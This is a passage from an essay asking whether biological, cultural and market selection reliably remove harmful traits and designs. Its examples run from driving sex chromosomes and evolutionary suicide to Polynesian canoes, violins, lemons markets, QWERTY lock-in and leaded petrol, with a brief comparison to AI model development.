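The idea that this kind of inheritance could destroy a species dates to Sergey Gershenson in 1928, according to *Selfish genetic elements*, a review of genes that spread at their carriers' expense. But extinction isn't inevitable. Hamilton pointed out that a mutation elsewhere in the genome that suppressed the driving Y would spread, because its carriers would have daughters when females were scarce. He thought this had probably happened in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, some strains of which have both a driving Y and genes that restrain it. In experiments by Hickey and Craig, a driving Y sometimes remained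 common and reduced the population, but in other cases its effect on the sex ratio quickly disappeared.

Hamilton knew of no other comparable driving Y chromosome. Such mutations may be very rare, or populations in which they arise without a suppressor may die out before anyone can study them. Naturalists can count only surviving species, so they probably underestimate how often this kind of harm occurs.

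Driving X chromosomes are more common in nature than driving Y chromosomes, and they spread about a third as fast. They produce extra daughters, so the population grows at first and collapses only when there are too few males to fertilize the females. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, reran Hamilton's model for X chromosomes of different strengths. The population died out when all of a male's sperm carried the X, as Hamilton had found, but it kept growing when 70 per cent of the sperm did.

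The threshold in their model is 1 − 1/(*zw*), where *z* is the number of offspring per female and *w* is the number of females that one male can fertilize. Hamilton set both to two, which gives 75 per cent. If a male could fertilize ten females, the threshold would be 95 per cent. A driving X below the threshold still replaces the normal X completely. Selection has not removed the driver, but the population survives because the harm is mild enough.

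Meng and Yamashita also studied a real driver, the gene *Stellate* on the X chromosome of fruit flies, which makes a protein that kills sperm. Sperm are produced through two cell divisions. In the first, the protein tends to go with the Y chromosome. In the second, it usually goes into only one of the two resulting cells, which spares about half the sperm that carry a Y. Across various strains, between 56 and 82 per cent of the surviving sperm carried an X, with an average of 73 per cent. Meng and Yamashita conclude that *Stellate* is probably weak enough to avoid causing extinction. The average is very close to the threshold for Hamilton's values, but those are the least favourable values the model considers, so the conclusion seems reasonable. Flies also need a suppressor of *Stellate*, located on the Y chromosome, because males become sterile when the gene is highly active.

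### Harm that everyone shares

Some variants help their carriers while damaging something that the whole population depends on. In a hypothetical insect species that normally eats grown plants, a variant might eat seedlings instead. Its carriers get more food but leave fewer plants for everyone in later years. Suppose that when a fraction *p* of the insects eat seedlings, those insects leave 1.1 − 0.3*p* offspring each and the others leave 1 − 0.3*p*. Seedling-eaters always leave 0.1 more, so they take over. Once every insect eats seedlings, each leaves 0.8 offspring and the population halves about every three generations. An insect that went back to eating grown plants would leave only 0.7, so selection doesn't reverse the change even as the population disappears.

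Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. The damage doesn't change how carriers fare relative to non-carriers, because both suffer it equally. The same reasoning counts against an old theory of ageing. August Weismann and Alfred Russel Wallace, contemporaries of Darwin, thought that animals age and die because this leaves more food for the rest of their species. *Does senescence promote fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans by causing death?*, an article on ageing in a small worm, explains why biologists came to doubt this. A mutant that kept reproducing would normally outcompete animals that aged and died, even if its success eventually caused them all to starve.

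In other models, populations go extinct for different reasons. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability, extinction*, plants and the fungi on their roots exchange nutrients. Under some conditions, each does better by taking a nutrient it doesn't need, because this weakens a partner that is harming it. The harm escalates until both die out. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* simulates animals choosing where to live. Selection usually makes the simulated population steadier, but extinction occurs when individuals do badly at low numbers and competition for resources takes a particular form.

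Evidence from real populations is much scarcer. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, itself a modelling paper, notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it empirically. It cites an exception, Fiegna and Velicer's study of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When these bacteria starve, they gather into mounds in which some cells become hardy spores and many others die. Some mutant strains produce more than their share of spores in a mixed group but very few on their own. In the laboratory, some of these mutants spread over repeated rounds of starvation until too few spores remained and the whole population died out. The experiment shows that evolutionary suicide can happen, but not how often it happens in nature.

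Selection between populations or species can sometimes remove genes and traits that selection within them favours. Hamilton expected that in a species whose members mate mostly with their neighbours, a driving Y chromosome would wipe out the population of one area, and normal immigrants would then refill it. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions several traits that may help individuals but make a species more likely to die out, including large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants.

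But this higher level of selection is usually slow. Frank explains that the more rounds of selection take place within groups for each round between them, the more the outcome depends on selection within groups. Selection between groups also acts by destroying whole groups, so it requires other groups that the harm hasn't reached. Some islands may escape if the insects that eat seedlings live on many islands, but if the insects can all reach one another's plants, there may be no unaffected population left to replace the ones that collapse.

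Sometimes the harm falls on other species too, as when cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air. These microbes use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. The oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. It damages cells that have no defences against it, and most life at the time had evolved without it. In economic terms, the oxygen was an externality. A cyanobacterium that produced less would have captured less energy and still been surrounded by its neighbours' oxygen, so selection among cyanobacteria did not favour stopping.

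Nobody knows how many species died, because microbes leave few identifiable fossils, and the evidence that oxygen caused a mass extinction is indirect. Other organisms evolved defences against oxygen or retreated to places without it, such as deep mud. Some evolved ways to use oxygen to get much more energy from food, and animals descend from them. This eventually benefited us, but selection didn't achieve it by removing the source of the harm.

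### Who is harmed, and when

Toxic mutations can be sorted by who suffers and at what point. Only some of them are ones that purifying selection reliably keeps rare.

| Who is harmed, and when | Example | What selection does |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier, before or during its breeding years | Haemophilia in men | Keeps it rare, at about μ/*s* when every carrier suffers, but new mutations replace the lost copies |
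| The carrier, but only with two copies | A recessive disease | Keeps it fairly rare, at about √(μ/*s*), with most copies in healthy carriers |
| The carrier, so slightly that *s* is below about 1/(2*N*) | Mildly harmful mutations in a small population | Has little effect, since luck decides |
| The carrier, after most of its breeding | Huntington's disease | Acts weakly, or not at all once breeding and care of the young are over |
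| The carrier, from a gene that also helps | The sickle-cell variant where malaria is common | Maintains it while the benefit lasts |
| The carrier, from a neighbour of a helpful variant | Probably some of the risk of Crohn's disease | Spreads it until recombination separates the two |
| The population, after the gene has spread by biasing inheritance | A driving Y chromosome | Spreads it, though selection may also favour genes that suppress it |
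| The whole population, after a resource runs short | Insects that eat seedlings; *Myxococcus* mutants | Spreads it within the population, and removes it only if the population dies out and others survive |
| Other species, at any time | Oxygen from cyanobacteria | Leaves it alone unless the harm also costs its producers more than it costs their rivals |

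## Where technology changes as species do, and where it does not

The filter argument's copying premise is that new designs copy those that worked. This copying plays the role of inheritance in biology. For the premise to hold, makers must copy successful designs more often than failed ones, and closely enough for the success to carry over. Researchers have tested parts of this premise on canoes, violins and a small wheel.

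### Polynesian canoes

A century after Alain wrote that the sea fashions boats, Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, tested a related idea on ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. One people began settling the region 2,500 to 3,000 years ago and then split into fairly isolated societies. If bad canoes drowned their crews, the parts that kept a canoe afloat should have changed at a different rate from its decoration.

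Rogers and Ehrlich used a three-volume survey from the 1930s, *Canoes of Oceania*, to record which of 134 features each island group had. They classed 96 features as functional, such as the way builders lashed the outrigger (a side float) to the hull, and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads. They calculated the distance between each pair of island groups by dividing the number of features that only one group had by the number that at least one had. If one group had features A, B and C and another had B, C and D, the distance was 2/4, or 0.5. They took a larger distance to mean faster change.

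Functional features differed less between island groups than symbolic ones. A standard test put the probability of chance producing such a large difference at about one in 76 million, but it treated the 55 pairs of island groups as independent, which they aren't, because each group appears in ten pairs. So Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the features between the two categories 10,000 times. They got a result at least as extreme in 56 of the shuffles, which is still fairly strong evidence. They suggested that purifying selection had slowed change in functional features, and cited models in which about half the people on long voyages may have died.

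The difference in rates is better established than its cause. Rogers and Ehrlich did not predict whether functional features would change faster or slower than decorative ones, so they would have counted either result as a sign of selection. Decoration is also a doubtful baseline, because they think islanders may have changed their decorations on purpose to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. If so, functional features may look slow only because decoration changed unusually fast.

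They also concede that builders may simply have taken care to keep designs that worked. This matters for the filter argument because such care, unlike selection by the sea, depends on somebody noticing which canoes fail. In a commentary on the study, Shennan (2008) points out that people sometimes copy what most others around them do, so a design can spread for reasons unrelated to its properties. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* likewise reports difficulty separating selection on canoes from biases in whom people copy.

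In *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, Beheim and Bell (2011) reanalysed the same survey. They merged or dropped some features for practical reasons, leaving 65, and compared 27 statistical models for predicting which island groups had which features. The models used settlement order, island type, island area and trading partners. Four models that combined ancestry with environment together received 99 per cent of the total weight, a measure of how well each model does relative to the others. No model predicted decoration well, but only four decorative features remained in the data.

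These results suggest that both inheritance and local conditions shaped the canoes, as the copying premise would lead us to expect. But an island group was less likely to have a feature if the region that settled it had that feature. High islands with reefs also tended to have fewer of the 65 features. Hawaii had 24 and New Zealand 23, compared with 34 in Fiji.

Beheim and Bell suggest that builders on these islands no longer needed some of the old features. New Zealand's trees were so large that a hull made from one trunk could be stable without an outrigger or a second hull, and both eventually disappeared there. The outrigger had not become dangerous. So a design's survival or disappearance doesn't prove whether it was good or bad. Another possibility is that the data leave out many features unique to Hawaii and New Zealand, because anthropologists were mostly interested in designs that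 had spread across Polynesia.

### Violin sound holes

Historians know much more about who made violins, and when. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) studied the holes that let sound out of the instrument's body and their role in air resonance, the low pitch at which air moving in and out of the holes strengthens the sound.

Air flows through a hole mostly near its edge, so a long, thin hole lets more air through than a round one of the same area. Tenth-century fiddles had round holes, and the violin eventually acquired holes shaped like an *f*. For the same area, this change roughly tripled the length of the edge and raised conductance, a measure of how easily air flows through, by about 50 per cent. In the model that Nia and colleagues used, sound power at the air resonance rises with conductance to the power 1.7, so the new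 shape roughly doubled the sound power.

They also measured 470 surviving violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona, Italy. Between about 1560 and 1745, the *f*-holes became about 30 per cent longer, and estimated power rose by about 60 per cent.

This could have happened without anyone planning it. Nicholas Makris, who led the research, explains on MIT's *Nicholas Makris* page that "if you try to replicate an instrument, you'll always have a little error". Suppose a maker builds two violins from the same pattern and uses the one with the longer *f*-holes as the next pattern. If the errors follow a bell curve, the longer holes will exceed the mean by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much the copies vary). Selection could therefore lengthen the holes by that amount in each generation.

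Nia and colleagues assumed that a generation of violins lasted a tenth of a year. The changes they observed up to the end of the Cremonese period were at least ten times slower than choosing the better of two violins in each generation would allow. So even if a generation lasted a whole year, accidental errors and a preference for the better violin would be enough to explain the change.

But small, deliberate changes would fit the measurements equally well, as Nia and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis is good evidence against sudden redesigns, but it doesn't show whether a maker lengthened the holes by accident or because he thought it would help. They also measured violins that people valued enough to keep for centuries, and air resonance is only a small part of what makes a violin good.

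Two French scientists, Félix Savart (1817) and François Chanot (1819), tried sudden redesigns of the violin. Their sound holes had edges 34 and 30 per cent shorter than those of classical *f*-holes, which Nia and colleagues estimate reduced power at the air resonance by 23 and 17 per cent, respectively. Neither design caught on. These failures illustrate the risk of moving a long way from a design that works, though two cases can't establish that planning is worse than copying.

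The Cremonese makers and their customers seem to have favoured louder violins, which were useful as ensembles and concert rooms grew. Selection for loudness would have worked just the same even if the louder instruments had slowly damaged players' hearing. Violin-making satisfied the copying premise, but that premise doesn't specify which qualities people copy.

### A wheel that people improved without understanding it

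What a seventeenth-century violin maker understood is hard to find out, so Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) studied improvement in a laboratory, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes, and each saw the settings and speeds from the previous person's last two attempts.

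Two things affect the wheel's speed. It turns more easily when the weights are near the hub, and gravity can give it a better start when they are arranged unevenly. After their attempts, participants looked at pairs of wheels and judged which would be faster. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding, as measured by this test, did not improve.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories dealt with only one of the two effects. These incomplete theories led the people who received them to explore fewer arrangements, and those people tended to miss the other effect.

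*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes that people can accumulate improvements without accurate causal understanding as long as they selectively copy successful solutions. However, *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* mentions a second study with a similar set-up in which understanding did help people improve the wheel.

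*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* criticizes this line of research for its artificial setting. Sitting at a screen is very different from learning to make a bow and poisoned arrows, track an animal and bring home the meat. The participants had also studied basic physics at school and formed ideas about how the wheel worked, so low scores on Derex's test don't mean they were varying the weights blindly.

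The experiment also gave participants ideal conditions for learning by copying. They got an accurate score after every attempt, the score measured exactly what they wanted to improve, and a bad wheel did no harm. A chain of people could not have made the wheel safer in the same way if its fault had taken ten years to appear.

Copying without understanding is also risky when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who don't know why a technique works may be unable to adapt it to new materials or surroundings. It discusses manioc, a root crop that people have learned to prepare without understanding the reason for every step. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days, which removes most of its cyanide.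 Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without this procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem there centuries later.

### What designers can do that mutation cannot

Engineers can often rule out a bad variant before building it at full size. In late 1901 the Wright brothers tested well over a hundred small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and rejected most of the shapes without flying them. Some violin makers can now do something similar. *A data-driven approach to violin making* describes computer simulations of thousands of violin tops, and a neural network trained on them to predict how a new shape would vibrate if it were carved.

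Boudry and Friederich think that foresight matters more in selection than in variation, because a technology will develop in the direction that intelligent selectors want even if its variants are random. But selectors can choose only on the basis of what they can detect. The Wright brothers could use their wind tunnel to measure a wing's lift, but not how the wing would age.

Designers also borrow from unrelated designs, whereas animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, although bacteria often take genes from other bacteria. Fijian builders gave their *ndrua*, a large double canoe, a type of rig from Micronesia that let sailors swap bow and stern to sail against the wind. Tongans and Samoans then based canoes of their own on the *ndrua*. In their models, Beheim and Bell found little sign of trade in sails and rigging, but they suspect their data is at fault because the oral histories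 are strong evidence of such trade. In a later study of the canoes, *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009) also found evidence of exchange between island groups.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that such mixing weakens selection on individual cultural traits. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports his argument that people learn from many sources and from their own experience, so a cultural trait often has no clear parent or line of descent. Copying may still be common, but it becomes harder to tell which earlier design was responsible for a product's success or failure.

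The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge built up a large collection of cornets, brass instruments similar to short trumpets. In *Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution* (2007), he and Ilya Temkin tried to reconstruct the cornet's history using the methods biologists use to draw family trees. The trees fitted the known history poorly because makers copied good ideas from their rivals, so one cornet could combine features from several lines. Makers could also bring back features that had gone out of use.

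An extinct trilobite species will not return, but an instrument maker can revive an old cornet from a drawing, a patent or an example in a museum. Competition can therefore remove a dangerous design from the market without removing the knowledge of how to make it. Borrowing also helps safety, because a company can adopt a rival's solution at once, whereas an animal can't acquire a useful gene from an unrelated species whenever it needs one.

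Some large systems don't belong to a population. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam has two floating gates, each about 210 metres long, that close to hold back storm surges. Engineers completed it in 1997, and it first closed against a storm in 2007. Because the Dutch built only one such barrier, there was no variation for selection to act on, as there would have been if they had built several different ones and copied those that held.

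The barrier's engineers still learned from earlier work. They used steel, pumps and computers that had been tried elsewhere, and they tested scale models. But selection among parts can't reveal every fault that arises when engineers first combine them.

In *Human culture subject to natural selection, Stanford study shows* (2008), a university press release, Rogers extends her research on canoes to civilization, warning that without better leadership ours may be "weeded out by natural selection, just like a bad canoe design". But unlike a canoe, a global civilization would leave no neighbours to learn from its failure.

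### Penrose, Eveleth and generalized Darwinism

The economist Edith Penrose (1952) thought that differences like these made biological comparisons unhelpful in economics. Her article *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* partly responded to Alchian, who had argued that competition selects profitable firms whatever their owners intend. Penrose objected that this leaves out why firms compete. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can support, but firms compete because people want to make money. Treating an innovation as a chance mutation also fails to explain why somebody introduced it.

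Penrose also pointed out that firms can deliberately change their environment, which is a serious difficulty for the filter argument. A boat cannot change the sea, but a company that sells a dangerous product can advertise it, lobby against restrictions on it or make it difficult for customers to switch to another. Alchian (1953) replied that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had used only to explain it. This answers Penrose's objection to the analogy better than it answers her point that firms can change the conditions that select them.

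The journalist Rose Eveleth makes a more political objection in *The Biggest Lie Tech People Tell Themselves — and the Rest of Us*, a 2019 article for *Vox*. She argues that when technology companies describe products such as facial recognition as the next stage of an inevitable evolution, they hide the choices of the people who build and sell those products. People who want to stop or change a product can then seem to be resisting nature.

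Eveleth is right that calling something evolution doesn't make it inevitable. But evolutionary explanations can include choice. A biologist can explain how greyhounds became fast by describing which dogs their breeders chose, and still hold the breeders responsible for any suffering that resulted. Her objection does apply to anyone who says "the market" will weed out dangerous products without saying who will reject them and why.

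The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen defend what they call generalized Darwinism, most fully in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). They argue that biological and social populations both involve variation, inheritance and selection, so the same general principles apply to both, even though the detailed mechanisms are very different. They say this is not an analogy between genes and habits, or between animals and firms.

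On this view, human intentions are part of the process and need explaining like everything else. An engineer's plan is a source of variation, and a customer's choice is a form of selection. So Penrose's observation that people act on purpose doesn't refute generalized Darwinism. But Hodgson and Knudsen also say that the general principles are not enough, and that we need to know the mechanisms in each case. If a theory applies equally to careful engineering and blind copying, we can't use it alone to predict whether dangerous designs will disappear.

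### Grading how Darwinian a process is

We can use the Darwinian spaces from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) to describe these differences without deciding whether technology "really" evolves. Each dimension of such a space is a feature that a process can have to a greater or lesser degree. One of his diagrams is a cube, with typical cases of natural selection near the corner where all three features are high.

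One of the three is how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. If copying is too inaccurate, a successful variant's advantages disappear in the next generation. Another is how much success depends on the individual's own character rather than luck or location. The third is what he calls continuity, meaning that similar variants have similar fitness, so small changes usually have small effects on fitness.

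Boudry and Friederich also consider, as further dimensions, how much variants borrow from outside their own line of descent and how far intelligent agents direct the process. Their marginal cases include empires, which can grow at their rivals' expense without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without the variation that natural selection needs.

The table compares canoes, aircraft and AI models on five dimensions. The entries are rough judgements because nobody has measured all three on a common scale.

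| Dimension | Polynesian canoes | Modern airliners | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Fairly high, but each canoe differs a little | Very high within a model, with many parts reused in the next | Exact for copies of one model, much lower when a developer trains a new one |
| Similar designs perform similarly | Mostly | Mostly, within limits that engineers have studied | Often, but with surprises that developers cannot reliably predict |
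| Success depends on the design itself | Strongly at sea, though weather and skill matter | Partly, along with price, finance and regulation | Partly, along with price, publicity and access to customers |
| Borrowing between lines | Some, through trade and migration | Extensive | Extensive, especially when developers publish their methods or models |
| Foresight | Some, from builders' experience | High, from physics, simulation and testing | High in choosing goals and tests, lower in predicting behaviour |

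Canoes change in a way that is closer to ordinary natural selection than airliners or AI models do, though builders' choices make the process somewhat different. Airliners differ much more, because engineers reject most bad designs on paper or in tests and regulators can refuse to approve others. AI models also differ greatly from species under natural selection while people control which models get copied. But they differ from airliners too, because AI developers understand much less about how their models work than aircraft engineers do about airliners.

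Boudry and Friederich compare this lack of understanding to traditional breeding. Farmers improved crops without knowing about DNA, but sometimes unexpectedly ended up with poisonous potatoes. The comparison supports their claim that selection by people needn't be blind just because they don't understand the mechanism. It also suggests that they will miss some harmful traits until they have the finished product.

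For the filter argument, continuity may be the most important of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions. A canoe's safe return is good evidence about another canoe with a slightly longer outrigger, but poor evidence about a ship ten times the size. If small changes can have large effects, even a close copy may behave differently, so copying what worked provides less protection.

### How foresight helps and how it adds risk

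The *Great Eastern*, designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, had nearly six times the tonnage of any earlier ship. Brunel reasoned that a ship's capacity grows with the cube of its length, while the water's resistance grows roughly with the square. A big enough ship could therefore carry enough coal for a voyage to Australia and back. Builders who changed their boats a little at a time would have needed many generations to reach that size.

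Brunel also used foresight to make the ship safer. He gave it a double hull without first having to lose a ship of that size, and it stayed afloat in 1862 when a rock near New York tore a gash about 25 metres long in the outer hull. But his calculations did not prevent every accident. During the ship's trials in 1859, a water heater around one of the funnels exploded and killed several stokers because somebody had left a valve closed.

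Foresight therefore weakens the copying premise, with two opposite effects on safety. It lets designers reject a bad idea before anyone is hurt, which selection alone can't do. It also lets them build something so different from earlier designs that the safety record of those designs is little guide to its risks. The net effect depends on whether designers' ability to predict harm keeps up with the size of the changes they make.

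Aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a new wing and then bend a real one until it breaks. AI developers can often predict how much a model's average score will improve with more training, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities it will gain. They can take steps as deliberate as Brunel's, but with a less reliable theory of the results. They can still test the finished model before releasing it, and those tests have to provide much of the protection that gradual copying gave the canoe builders.

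## What markets remove and what they keep

Manufacturers copy what sells, so a harmful product disappears from a market only if the harm reduces its sales. Suppose a kettle's handle comes off and its owner scalds her hand. She can see the harm, knows the kettle caused it, suffers it herself, and can buy a different kettle the next day. If enough owners have the same experience, shops will stop stocking that kettle. Under these four conditions, the filter argument's visibility and cost premises both hold.

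If any of these conditions fails, the kettle may keep selling. Its lining might shed a toxic metal that nobody can taste. It might give its owner a rash that she blames on her soap. It might be safe for her but come from a factory that poisons its neighbours, or every kettle in the shops might have the same bad handle. Alchian and Friedman may still be right that competition removes unprofitable firms, but firms can make a profit from these kettles.

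### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones. He used the example of second-hand cars, where Americans call the bad ones lemons. An owner learns over time whether her car is good, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for people with good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on offer then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of medium-quality cars keep theirs too.

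In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But suppose the price is 1. Only people whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Such a car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. In general, at a price *p* the average quality is *p*/2, which is worth only 3*p*/4 to buyers. This is always less than the price, so nobody sells a car.

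The market would work if sellers, like buyers, couldn't tell good cars from bad. Sellers would offer all their cars at any price above 1, the average quality would be 1, and buyers would pay up to 1.5. But good and bad cars would sell equally well, so trade would not remove the bad ones. A market can therefore work smoothly even when its products carry a danger that neither buyers nor sellers know about.

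Hidden quality also affects what manufacturers make. A company that spends extra on safer wiring can't charge more for it if customers can't detect the difference, and a rival that uses cheap wiring can undercut it. Akerlof points out that good quality mainly benefits sellers as a group, because it raises the average by which buyers judge them all. More harmful designs may then be copied more, which would make the covariance between harm and number of copies in the Price equation positive.

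Akerlof also describes ways to solve the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a bad product by not buying the brand again, and a restaurant chain by the motorway gives travellers some idea of what to expect. Governments license doctors and barbers. But brands and chains work only if customers eventually find out how good the product is. A diner knows by the end of the meal whether it tasted good, but if a preservative damages her kidneys after 20 years, she won't know which of thousands of meals to blame. Licensing can help with a hidden danger, but only if the people who set the standards know about it.

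Lecture notes from MIT contrast Akerlof's result with the "full disclosure principle", which is roughly its inverse. If sellers can cheaply prove how good their products are, the company with the safest kettle will publish its test results. Buyers will then think less of the remaining kettles, so the company with the next safest has a reason to publish too, and eventually only the worst stay silent. Disclosure could make markets much better at removing dangerous products without a regulator, but it only works if a test can detect the danger and buyers trust the result and care about it. Buyers have less reason to care if the product endangers somebody else.

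### When other people bear the harm

Even well-informed buyers may choose a product whose harm falls on strangers. Suppose two boiler designs heat a house equally well and start with equal market shares. One is cheaper because its manufacturer left out a safety device, and if it explodes, it mainly damages the house next door. Its sales grow, say, 5 per cent faster per quarter than the other's.

After 20 quarters, the ratio of risky to safe boilers is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, so the risky design has about 73 per cent of the market (2.65/3.65). This happens without anyone deceiving the buyers, who have saved money.

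Now suppose courts make the manufacturer compensate the neighbours, so it raises its prices, which cuts the risky boiler's growth factor by 8 per cent, to 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966. If we start again from equal shares, the ratio after 20 quarters is about 0.50 and the risky design has about 33 per cent of the market.

A penalty that amounts to a cut of less than about 4.8 per cent only slows the boiler's spread, because it doesn't cancel the original advantage. With a cut of 4 per cent, the risky design still reaches 54 per cent after 20 quarters. Small penalties seem quite likely in practice, since many victims can't prove what harmed them or can't afford to sue.

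The timing of the penalty also matters. If the courts act only after the risky boiler has reached a 73 per cent share, the 8 per cent cut still leaves it with 57 per cent five years later. A falling share may not reduce harm, either. If sales of the safe boiler grow by 10 per cent a quarter, quarterly sales of the risky one more than triple during the 20 quarters in which its share falls from a half to a third. More people then live beside a risky boiler, even though selection is reducing its share.

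### When a better product cannot get started

Unlike the boilers, some products become more useful as more people adopt them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to choose one side, the others follow. No driver then has a reason to change, even if the other side would have been better for everyone.

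Arthur's model has two kinds of buyer, in equal numbers, who choose between technologies A and B. A buyer of the first kind naturally prefers A and gets a value of *a* + *rn*ᴬ from it, where *n*ᴬ is the number of people who already have A and *r* is how much value each of them adds. She gets *b* + *rn*ᴮ from B, so she chooses B only if its lead, *n*ᴮ − *n*ᴬ, is greater than (*a* − *b*)/*r*. Suppose this threshold is nine, and buyers who prefer B have the same threshold for choosing A. Once either technology leads by ten, every later buyer chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

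If the two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, the lead rises and falls as in a coin-tossing game, and it takes 100 purchases on average for one technology to get ten ahead. Each technology is equally likely to win. If the winner has 1,000 users when a safer rival appears, and buyers value the extra safety as much as having 200 other users, the existing users would all be better off switching together, but nobody wants to go first. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the paper, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse this kind of lock-in. A penalty like the one on the boilers might therefore have little effect.

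The best-known example comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and arrived at a layout close to modern QWERTY. By the 1890s, other mechanisms had solved the jamming problem, but the industry was settling on QWERTY anyway. It did so even though some machines had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose middle row held ten letters that are enough to write more than 70 per cent of English words.

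David explains this by the spread of touch typing, which early teachers adapted to QWERTY. A typist's skill was useful only on the layout they had learned, so each office that bought a QWERTY typewriter gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave other offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they switched to QWERTY.

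David thought QWERTY was the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's layout supposedly repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors* (1996), a shorter version of their case published in Reason, explains that the Navy study compared the Dvorak typists' first and last test scores but averaged the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists, which made the QWERTY typists' improvement look smaller. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

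In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. With further practice, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. The test was small, and retraining people who already know QWERTY doesn't tell us much about which layout is better for a beginner, but it is better evidence than the Navy study. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports from the late 1880s of fast typists on rival machines, so QWERTY faced real competition. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argued that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient adaptations to the needs of their users.

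QWERTY is a poor example of a market choosing a much worse product. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that no rival has offered enough of an advantage to justify changing, but a slightly worse standard could still survive because switching is expensive. Railways have a similar problem. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, says that new lines have nearly always used the same gauge (the distance between the rails) as the lines they join, even when their engineers preferred another. In such markets, a safer design has to be better by more than the cost of switching to replace the existing one.

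### Leaded petrol

In 1921, chemists working for General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead made petrol engines perform better, according to Chemistry World. It stopped "knocking", which happens when some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment, and so let manufacturers build more powerful cars. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and drivers could notice the benefit the first time they drove up a hill.

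People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, according to the World Economic Forum's *Leaded petrol officially eliminated in 'milestone' for global health* (2021). In 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died and dozens went to hospital after suffering convulsions. The manufacturer suspended sales of leaded petrol the next year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General called for further research but found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. By the 1970s, almost all the petrol in the world contained lead.

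The refinery deaths were easy to see and trace, but the victims weren't the customers. The harm to the public was much harder to see. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) associates leaded petrol with heart disease, stroke, cancer and developmental delays in children. All of these have other causes, so a doctor could not trace a patient's illness to a particular tank of petrol. Rob de Jong, a UNEP official, calls the fuel a mistake from the start but says people may not have known it at the time. That may be true of most drivers, but it is a weak excuse for the industry after 1924.

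Better information alone would not have changed what drivers bought. In a city with a million similar cars, a driver who gives up leaded petrol removes about a millionth of the lead in the air, so her children breathe almost as much lead as before, and her engine runs worse. The harm falls on buyers and non-buyers of leaded petrol alike, as it did with the insects that ate seedlings, so it gives neither group an advantage.

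Governments were mainly responsible for removing lead from petrol. In the 1970s the United States began to limit other pollutants in car exhaust, and manufacturers met the limits by fitting catalytic converters, which are expensive and which lead can ruin. The government therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. Owners of new cars now had a selfish reason to avoid lead, but only because of the exhaust rules. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

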